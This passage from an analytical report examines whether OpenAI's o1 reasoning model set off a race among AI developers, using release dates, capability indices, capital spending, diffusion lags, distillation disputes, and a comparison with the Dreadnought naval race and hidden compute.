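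### Six months of releases

The table gives the date on which each developer first released a general reasoning model, with DeepSeek's full R1 as an extra row.

| Date | Developer | Model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
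| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 130 |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI | Grok 3 | 158 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had also announced a mathematics-only model on 16 November. OpenAI released the full o1 in December and announced its successor, o3, on 20 December, the day after Google's release. The o3 announcement was the last in a series of daily launches that OpenAI had already planned, so its date is weak evidence that OpenAI was reacting to Google.

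### Who had started before o1

Several of these teams had been working on similar methods before o1-preview appeared. DeepSeek took the group comparison from a paper on mathematical reasoning that its researchers had published in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Alibaba used the same algorithm in mathematics models it released that August. Google DeepMind had announced AlphaProof in July, which used reinforcement learning on mathematical proofs that a computer could check. AlphaProof was a specialised system rather than a general language model, but Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that several Google teams had been making progress on reasoning software in the preceding months.

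The start of Anthropic's reasoning work is harder to date. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that in the months before o1 Anthropic's models were already producing hidden "thinking" text before their answers. A model can be prompted to do this without reasoning training, so the hidden text doesn't show that Anthropic had begun such training. There is no good public evidence of when xAI started.

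The most informative account comes from Flood Sung, a researcher at Moonshot. Sung wrote in early 2025 that a colleague had found more than a year earlier that long step-by-step working helped a small model with arithmetic. Moonshot gave the finding little priority, mainly because long answers cost more to produce, and concentrated on models that could read longer documents. Sung wrote that o1 then removed any doubt that the approach worked. Sung was recalling these events after they had led to a successful model at Moonshot, but the account is more believable because it does not flatter the company.

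DeepSeek also acknowledged OpenAI's influence. The version of its paper from January 2025 credited o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening a model's reasoning. DeepSeek had published the algorithm long before, but did not release a reasoning model until after OpenAI had shown what one could do. (OpenAI also claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, which would have made following easier.)

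Some rivals may have reacted to news of the method before OpenAI released o1. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which some employees thought might be a breakthrough because it could solve school-level mathematics problems. If the report led rivals to look more closely at reinforcement learning, their work in early 2024 was partly a response to OpenAI, but nobody has published evidence that the report had this effect.

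Some of these companies would probably have built reasoning models without o1. Three of them had already applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, and the algorithm was public. They might have taken several months longer, perhaps a year, but a delay of many years seems very unlikely.

### The capability record

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI puts o1-preview at 135.8 and the full o1 at 142.7.

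The first of those gains is less impressive than it looks. In October 2024 Anthropic released a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI does not count as a reasoning model. It scored 134.3, and the 1.5-point difference between it and o1-preview is well within the margin of error. The full o1 was clearly better than the best non-reasoning model of December 2024, which scored 135.2. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, o1 led the index for just over three months, compared with a median of about seven weeks for leading models since February 2024.

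Epoch AI estimated when progress sped up by fitting two straight lines to the record scores of 2021 to 2025. The best fit put the change of slope at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, an increase in the rate that Epoch AI rounds to 90 percent. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on random samples of the data and got a 90 percent range of March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date, all of it before the release of o1-preview.

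This does not conclusively rule out the release of o1 as the cause of the acceleration, because the calculation requires the two lines to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning training raised scores all at once and also made them rise faster, the calculation will date the change too early.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped this requirement and compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later scores. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models gained 6.

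These two lines give the size of the distortion. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at about 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. Extended backwards, they meet in early February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use a reasoning model. A break in April 2024 is therefore consistent with a real change in September.

However, progress seems to have sped up before o1. The best score barely rose in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 in March 2023 to 126.5 in February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead. It then reached 130 by June and, among non-reasoning models, 134.3 by October. That is about 12 points a year, not far below the later pace of reasoning models. The slow first year was partly because GPT-4 was so far ahead at release that its rivals needed a year to catch up. Once they had, the lead began to change hands often, and scores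 were rising quickly before OpenAI released o1-preview. This fits the view that competition drives progress.

Another measure gives equally uncertain dates. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the start of faster progress on this measure to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024. The two analyses use much the same data but differ by more than half a year, so neither can establish whether the acceleration came before or after o1.

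Even the more favourable analysis does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. Epoch AI notes that at about the same time, developers also began letting models use more compute per question and using more reinforcement learning of other kinds. The three measures on which progress accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. The fourth, in which models get five attempts at writing a program and cannot use outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

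A better method would make scores rise faster even if no laboratory worked harder than before. Epoch AI's findings are therefore good evidence that the innovation mattered, but not that it caused laboratories to race.

The overhang could explain part of the faster trend. Developers initially used so little compute for reinforcement learning that they could increase the amount many times over by moving compute from other work, which they can't do forever. For this reason, *METR time horizons*, another LessWrong post, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Epoch AI's index showed no slowdown by June 2026, when the record stood at 162.5 and the trend since o1 implied 162.0.

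### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Investors also reacted to reasoning models. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, which is roughly the opposite of expecting a race. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million. That figure excluded research, failed experiments and hardware purchases, though many people took it as the cost of matching OpenAI. DeepSeek had published it a month earlier. The new developments by late January were R1's high quality and the success of DeepSeek's app, which had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

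The companies that buy the most chips did not cut their spending plans. Three days before the fall, Meta had announced capital spending of $60 to $65 billion for 2025, and it kept to that plan two days after the fall. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought it was too early to know what DeepSeek's work meant for spending. Microsoft kept its plan to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June. On 4 February, Alphabet announced capital spending of about $75 billion for 2025, up from $52.5 billion. Two days later, Amazon announced about $100 billion. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, argued that when computing becomes cheaper, customers use so much more of it that total spending rises.

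Microsoft and Meta had published their figures before the shock, so R1 cannot have caused them. Alphabet and Amazon published theirs afterwards, but companies plan budgets of this size over months, and neither presented its budget as a response to DeepSeek. R1 seems to have done little to raise or lower these budgets.

### Spending on data centres

The four companies then spent more than they had planned. Tom's Hardware, using figures compiled by the Financial Times, put their combined capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the plans in billions of dollars.

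| Company | Plan for 2026 as of January | As of July | As of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter of 2026, they spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its spending plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity, so the lower total does not mean that any company wanted to build less.

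Fitzgerald's figures imply that the companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so spending grew by roughly 64 percent in 2025. Alphabet's spending had already grown by 63 percent in 2024, and most of that year had passed before o1-preview appeared. The large increase in 2025 therefore continued a boom that was already under way. If the companies keep to their plans, spending will grow by nearly 80 percent in 2026, but that is two years after the innovation.

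Most of the spending also serves purposes other than developing new models. The three companies with cloud businesses rent out much of their computing power, and their customers want more of it. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue rose 103 percent in a year, which the company attributed to demand for AI products, ordinary cloud services and sales of its own chips. Alphabet's capital spending rose at a similar rate, 114 percent, over the same period. At Microsoft, revenue from the cloud service Azure rose 48 percent while capital spending rose only about 30 percent, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

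Amazon fits this explanation less well. Fitzgerald reports that capital spending in its cloud division doubled in a year, while Jassy expected the division's revenue to grow by a little over 40 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. Amazon is building for demand it expects later, and a company doing that may also fear leaving the market to others. Jassy described the spending as a response to a "once in a lifetime opportunity". Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they present their results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google that quarter.

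Customer demand is hard to separate completely from the effect of the new method, because a reasoning model that writes thousands of words of working before it answers uses far more computing power than a model that answers immediately. Google's models were processing almost 32 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute in late 2026, four times as many as a year earlier. If the average request had used twice as many tokens as before, the number of requests would only have doubled. Google does not publish how much of the growth came from longer requests and how much from additional ones. Some of the demand for data centres therefore results from reasoning training, but it reaches the companies as ordinary orders from customers.

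Probably only a small part of this investment went into the method itself. According to Denain and Wu's figures, all of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost $5 billion, which is 2 percent of what the four large companies invested that year. The comparison is rough, because a data centre lasts for years while research compute is an annual cost. Still, if every frontier laboratory had doubled its research spending because of o1, the effect on total investment would have been hard to see.

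### Applying the four tests

Reasoning training most clearly affected the direction of developers' work. Within a year, they moved a great deal of compute into it. OpenAI said that it had used about ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for o3 used about a tenth as much compute as the first stage of training, and a slide from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 implied that the two stages used equal amounts for that model. OpenAI had typically used far more training compute for each new generation, but it did not do so for GPT-5, partly because it was getting better returns from reasoning training. All the frontier laboratories eventually moved compute into reasoning training, which suggests that the method mattered to them.

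The evidence on timing is mixed. Every rival released its reasoning model after o1-preview, but at least three had worked on closely related methods earlier, and scores had begun to rise faster by the spring of 2024. o1 probably turned existing, scattered research projects into a priority, as Sung describes at Moonshot.

The excess test gives different results for capability and money. Reasoning models improved about twice as fast as the older trend, at least on tests that computers can mark. Capital spending also grew quickly, but mostly in line with the previous boom and with demand. The results may differ because reasoning training was so cheap at first that developers could speed up without spending more in total. Outsiders can't check this explanation without figures for how each laboratory divided its research compute in late 2024.

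There is direct evidence that laboratories reacted to reasoning models, but no public memo as clear as the ones about Google in 2019 or Gemini in 2025. Bloomberg reported that o1 made some people at Google DeepMind worry that they had fallen behind. After DeepSeek released R1, The Information reported that Meta had set up four teams to study DeepSeek's work. Sam Altman called R1 impressive on 27 January and wrote that OpenAI "will pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had announced on 17 January that it would arrive in a couple of weeks, so DeepSeek can't have brought it forward by much. On 6 February OpenAI began to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning. It had hidden its models' reasoning since September, partly to protect its lead, while DeepSeek had shown R1's from the start.

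OpenAI's success encouraged DeepSeek, whose own success then put pressure on OpenAI. Such mutual influence is characteristic of a race, but the two companies and their main rivals had already been competing closely for months before o1. The clearest effect of reasoning training was to change which method they competed to improve.

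## How fast ideas spread, and what that does to a race

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but within six months of the model's release several rivals had released reasoning models of their own. The diffusion lag is the time between one developer's first use of a method or capability and a rival's matching it. A short lag gives the first developer little time to profit from its lead, but it also keeps rivals close enough to overtake it.

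### How ideas leave a laboratory

Ideas spread most openly through publication. Rivals can learn a whole method from a paper, as they did from Google's transformer paper, but developers also publish smaller things that make copying easier. Ben Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) examines how other developers came to build models like GPT-3. OpenAI had not released the software it used to train GPT-3 across many chips. Nvidia extended its own public software, Megatron-LM, to do the same job, and at least four other teams used it in similar projects. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, because each published tool, dataset or smaller model makes the unpublished model easier to reproduce.

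The savings can be large. Meta published OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, in May 2022. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' summary of Cottier's case studies, estimates that the compute for Meta's project cost about $6 million, including trial runs and failures. Its equivalent estimate for OpenAI's GPT-3 is $49 million, though the figure could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. Better chips explain part of the difference, and public knowledge and software explain some of the rest.

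Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. This immediately gives the capability to people who could never have trained the model, but the weights alone do not show how the developer produced them. DeepSeek released both the weights of R1 and a description of its training. Several Chinese companies then released weights too, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and Baidu cited DeepSeek as a reason for doing so.

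Researchers also spread ideas when they gossip or change jobs. This helps leaders as well as followers, because the richest laboratories can hire from everyone else. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek trained smaller models that Alibaba had built on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to give them R1's reasoning ability. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on the AIME mathematics exam. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9 percent, so a very small model can't gain all of the larger model's abilities through distillation.

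The last channel is simply knowing that something works. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system predicted protein shapes far better than earlier programs. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a system that scored 80 on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did.

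Merely knowing that GPT-3 existed may have mattered most to the laboratories best able to respond. Like Gwern, Rethink Priorities concludes that DeepMind and Google had the resources to build a model like GPT-3 but did not appreciate how useful it would be. Cottier guesses that GPT-3's existence sped up their work by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell whether they reacted to inside information, to the paper or to the excitement that followed. That excitement grew mainly after people began posting examples of what GPT-3 could do. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told him that work on larger language models had started before GPT-3, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

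### What secrecy can stop

If a laboratory stops publishing papers and weights, its rivals can still learn from universities and from one another. They can also learn about the laboratory's own work, because staff can leave and take what they know with them, and customers can collect the model's answers and train on them. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but anyone could see from the test results that it worked.

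A laboratory that also wants to hide the news has to keep the model to itself and give up the revenue, and even then people may talk about it. In 2020 a journalist appears to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or an early version of it, 11 months before the company announced it.

Delaying publication can still slow rivals for a while. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months, and that DeepMind held back the paper on Gopher, its own larger model, for nine. He thinks both delays slowed others down significantly. But a senior member of OpenAI told an interviewer that the wait had been tense, because a rival might have published first.

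### The measured lags

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared their hacking skills in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more recent comparisons.

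| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-3's publication to a better model at DeepMind | 2020 | 7 months | Rethink Priorities |
| From GPT-3's publication to an equally good model that researchers could download | 2020–2022 | 23 months | Rethink Priorities |
| Best open-weight model behind best closed model, many tests | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese model behind best US model, many tests | Since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
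| Open-weight models behind closed ones, AISI's hacking tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, Epoch AI's hacking index | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The GPT-3 figures start from publication, but OpenAI had the model earlier. If OpenAI could have published four months sooner, DeepMind's real lag was at least 11 months. Outsiders also couldn't see when DeepMind matched GPT-3. Counting from paper to paper would have given a lag of at least 16 months, so part of the response that looked slow to outsiders in 2020 had taken place in private.

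To get its four-month figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the latest date on which it would not have been clearly worse than the best closed model. If the open-weight model has to score higher rather than roughly tie, the lag grows to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and because closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as measured by public tests.

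AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. The most demanding network described takes an attacker 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as a model from seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best. The lag therefore depends on whether a rival has to match one skill or a long sequence of them. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

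The gap between closed frontier laboratories is smaller than these figures suggest. AISI reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It warns that its July result does not show how soon open-weight models will match those jumps.

The top-ranked model also changes often. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's 352-day lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index in February 2024. It was the first of 17 models to top the index between then and June 2026, and Epoch AI found that they stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index.

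A new leading model sometimes comes from the company that was already leading. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, so the company led for 194 days in a row. In 2025, its o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro also led in succession. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

### Matching is not copying

These lags do not show that a method spread from one laboratory to another, because a rival may match a capability with a different method, more compute, or an idea it already had. For example, DeepSeek had published the algorithm behind R1 before o1 appeared, so the 130 days between o1-preview and R1 do not measure how long it took to copy OpenAI.

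Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research behind it, someone else would have taken about six months to make the same discovery. The range is again 1 to 18 months. If six months is right, publication sped up rivals by months rather than years.

A method can also spread much faster than the products that use it. Epoch AI repeats a claim, heard only by word of mouth, that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning training within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model 165 days after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of that time on things other than working out the method.

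### A smaller prize and a closer rival

Quick copying shrinks the inventor's reward. If being the only developer with a new method is worth $1 billion a month, the inventor gains $4 billion when rivals take four months to match it and $24 billion when they take two years. A laboratory that gives its search a one-in-four chance of success should spend at most $1 billion on it if it expects a four-month lead, but up to $6 billion if it expects two years.

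The difference is larger in a growing market. If a lead is worth $1 billion in the first month and its monthly value triples every year, which is close to the growth rate of OpenAI's revenue, a four-month lead is worth $4.6 billion and a two-year lead is worth $83 billion.

A short lag also limits the damage to the laboratory that comes second, which goes without the method for only four months. If the prize and the loss in the earlier worked example represent a two-year lead, both would be a sixth as large with a four-month lead. Quick copying would almost eliminate the race to invent in that example. When the method has an 80 percent chance of working, each laboratory's effort would fall from 0.67 to 0.07, and the amount that rivalry adds to it would fall from 0.27 to less than 0.01.

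When ideas spread quickly, the race to exploit what everyone already knows intensifies, because laboratories stay close together. Suppose that a laboratory can finish its next model up to six months sooner by adding staff and chips and by shortening its tests. If it starts four months behind, it can end up two months ahead and gain $2 billion. If it starts two years behind, the same effort leaves it 18 months behind, and it gains nothing. The leader, too, needs to hurry only if another laboratory is close enough to pass it. This agrees with race models in which firms try hardest when they are close together.

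The example oversimplifies by assuming that the inventor's advantage disappears as soon as a rival matches the method. The inventor may keep customers through habit or contracts, and it may have used its four months to find the next improvement.

After o1, laboratories all moved compute into reasoning training, which looks more like a race to exploit the technique. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that small leads make it hard to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, so a developer that stops improving soon has nothing distinctive to sell.

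Laboratories still do their own research. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that firms will do too little research if others can share its benefits. But Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai would have little reason to use so much of their compute for experiments if copying were free.

### When everyone has the idea but not the chips

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If all three learn a method that doubles what each chip can achieve, Anthropic still has a tenfold advantage. The advantage grows if the method, like the transformer, works better at scale. By Gan's equation, a laboratory with ten times as much research compute as another improves about 3.2 times as fast.

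Learning a method takes less time than using it. Epoch AI notes that even a follower that completely understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

Yet the followers have stayed closer than their compute would suggest. Suppose every developer's compute triples each year, and better methods, available to all, make it 2.5 times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 14 months to reach the leader's present level. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, which is the lag expected from about a threefold disadvantage in compute rather than a tenfold one.

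Distillation could explain much of that difference. Epoch AI guesses that it makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one reason. Other possible explanations for the seven months are that the best Chinese developers may have more than a tenth of the leader's compute, and that some of their models may do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use.

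A follower can use distillation to catch up but not to take the lead, because distillation requires a better model to learn from. Once it has caught up, the follower can try a new idea of its own, so a laboratory with little compute might still surprise one with more.

### Accusations of distillation

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with the model. The researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that an exchange might contain around 10,000 tokens, which would give MiniMax 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but that broad reasoning ability usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning.

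Outsiders can rarely settle disputes over whether one developer trained its model on another's outputs. Some analysts compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and one comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. But Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on data from DeepSeek's.

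How a rival made its progress affects how much the leader should worry. A rival that mostly copied answers will struggle to move ahead alone, while one that found its own method might overtake the leader. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking tasks but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A developer that accuses a competitor of distillation also has an interest in this explanation, because it makes the competitor's achievement look smaller.

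A laboratory that fears distillation can hide its model's reasoning, block suspicious accounts or sell its best models only to chosen customers. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI already limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Whatever the motive, this also makes the model harder to distil. Such limits lengthen the lag, so they should make inventing more rewarding and leave fewer rivals close enough to overtake the leader. Full and immediate publication would remove the lag and, in Gan's model, the contest as well.

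## Hidden compute and the comparison with the Dreadnought race

A laboratory can match a rival's advance only if it knows or suspects that the advance exists. People who expect a breakthrough to start a race often compare it to the British battleship HMS Dreadnought. In the Dreadnought naval race, each side could watch the other's ships being built, but a laboratory can change what its chips are doing without rivals seeing any difference.

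### The ship

Battleships built around 1900 usually had four heavy guns and many lighter ones. Dreadnought had ten heavy guns, eight of which could fire to the same side, and steam turbines made it about three knots faster than most older battleships. Britain started building it in October 1905 and finished it in December 1906. It was built unusually fast, partly because the navy had stockpiled materials and used gun turrets meant for two other ships.

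Other navies had similar plans. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a proposal for an all-big-gun battleship in 1903. Japan started one in May 1905, but a shortage of money and heavy guns forced it to fit guns of different sizes. In March 1905 the US Congress approved two battleships that became all-big-gun ships, and work on them began in December 1906. Without Dreadnought, some navy would probably have started a ship of this kind within about a year, although the American ships were slower and did not enter service until 1910.

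By the timing test, Dreadnought did not start the race, because Germany's challenge to the British navy began before the ship was built. German naval laws of 1898 and 1900 had committed the country to a large battle fleet, and the second law set a target of 38 battleships.

The Dreadnought erased part of Britain's naval lead because it made all older battleships less valuable, and Britain had at least twice as many of them as Germany. Some British critics complained that the navy had thrown away its advantage. Defenders of the ship answered that other countries were about to build similar ones anyway, so Britain had better be first.

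Germany started no battleships for almost two years after August 1905. It had to redesign its ships, and the new ones cost about 50% more than the old ones. They were also too big for the Kiel Canal, which Germany didn't finish widening until 1914. The table shows how many of the new ships each country included in its yearly building programme. The counts include battlecruisers, which were faster than battleships and had thinner armour.

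| Programme year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |

Britain slowed down for three years after its breakthrough because a new government wanted to save money, while Germany went from no ships to four. Britain reacted strongly in 1909. By August 1914 it had 29 of the new ships in service, including one that belonged to Australia, and Germany had 17. Dreadnought changed what the two countries built and gave Germany a better chance of catching up, but most of the acceleration came later and had a different immediate cause.

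### The scare of 1909

That cause was the British navy's growing suspicion that Germany was secretly collecting gun turrets and their mountings in advance, so that it could finish its ships sooner than its published programme implied. These were among the slowest parts to make, and companies such as Krupp made them indoors, so foreign naval officers couldn't count them as they could the hulls in German shipyards. H. H. Mulliner, who ran a British arms company that wanted orders for gun mountings, had been warning the government since 1906 that Krupp was expanding.

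In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that Germany might have 17 of the new ships by the spring of 1912. The leader of the opposition, Arthur Balfour, thought it could have more than 20. Ministers had been arguing over whether to order four or six ships that year, and they eventually ordered eight.

Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service in April 1912. The British suspicion had some basis, because the German navy had promised contracts for two ships before its parliament voted the money. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, said he had done this to get a better price. British officials had estimated how much German factories could produce and feared that Germany was producing that much, as American officials did with Soviet missiles in the missile gap half a century later.

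So even this race was only partly visible, and the British could not see the part that limited how fast Germany could build. But the uncertainty could not last long, because a battleship built in secret has to leave the shipyard eventually, and by 1912 anyone could count the German fleet.

### What outsiders can see of AI development

Data centres are easier to watch than gun factories. Epoch AI follows the largest ones by satellite, and a site's cooling equipment and power supply give a rough idea of how many chips it can run. Chipmakers report their sales, and Epoch AI also estimates how much compute each large developer uses, but none of this information shows what the chips are being used for.

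Outsiders usually don't know how a laboratory divides its compute between research and customers, or how large its training runs are. Anthropic's split became public only because the company wanted to sell shares. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) attributes the disclosure to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, who said that people often overestimate the figure, but IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* attributes it to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer.

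A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would finish such a run in 29 days. In a year, the same cluster could train one very large model or a dozen smaller ones, so observers can learn little about its models from a satellite photograph.

Outsiders cannot see internal models either. On 4 December Kaplan published a chart that included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model available to customers. The public learned of the August model about four months later, and only because Anthropic chose to mention it.

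Suppose a laboratory uses 30 percent of its compute for research. It then raises that share to 60 percent and adopts a method that needs a third as much compute for the same result. Its effective research compute grows sixfold without any new chips or buildings. In Gan's equation, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so the laboratory would improve about 2.4 times as fast.

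Such a change may leave some traces. Staff may talk, and customers might notice slower answers or tighter limits unless the new method also reduces the compute needed to serve them. By contrast, when Britain wanted eight more battleships in 1909, it had to build eight hulls, and the first took more than two years to finish, so a rival had time to notice and respond.

The four tests are weakest in this situation because outsiders cannot see when or in what direction the laboratory responds, and its total spending looks normal.

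### Mistaking a rival's progress

Some proposals for keeping the peace between AI powers depend on each side seeing what the other is doing. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the United States and China deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that nears superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost everything. Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither country could reliably tell when to carry out the threat.

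In his view, chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress because a better algorithm or architecture may matter more. Progress may also come in bursts that end before anyone understands them, and it may be spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying would fill some of the gaps, but it is provocative because an agent who can check on a rival's progress can also steal from that rival.

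A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that China is about to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new architecture and do nothing until it is too late. If each side knows that the other is worried, each has a reason to strike first.

Arnold uses DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials, as an example, but it is not a good example of secrecy because DeepSeek had already published the algorithm and the cost of the underlying model. The officials had apparently missed this information or failed to see why it mattered, so better monitoring would not necessarily have helped them.

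Companies cannot legally sabotage one another, but they can make milder versions of both mistakes. A company that overestimates a rival may rush unnecessarily, and one that underestimates a rival may relax. Hidden compute makes both mistakes more likely, which makes it easier for companies' beliefs about their rivals to start a race.

### When a slowdown is worth keeping

Hiding progress also makes it harder for developers to agree to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models when two firms will slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research and institutions raise a safety threshold at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Above it, there is an ongoing risk of a disaster that permanently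 ends both firms' profits, and this risk may grow as the firm moves further above the threshold.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at the lower rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the chance of disaster per unit of time above the threshold is a constant λ. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Both firms race when λ is less than this, because the extra growth outweighs the danger for each of them.

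Now suppose a firm with a small lead expects its rival to race regardless. If the firm slows to speed g for a while, it avoids the danger until the rival catches up, but it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. This is larger than the previous figure because the firm also loses ground to its rival. If λ lies between the two figures, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, although both would be better off pacing. If λ is above the higher figure, pacing is an equilibrium and racing without end is not.

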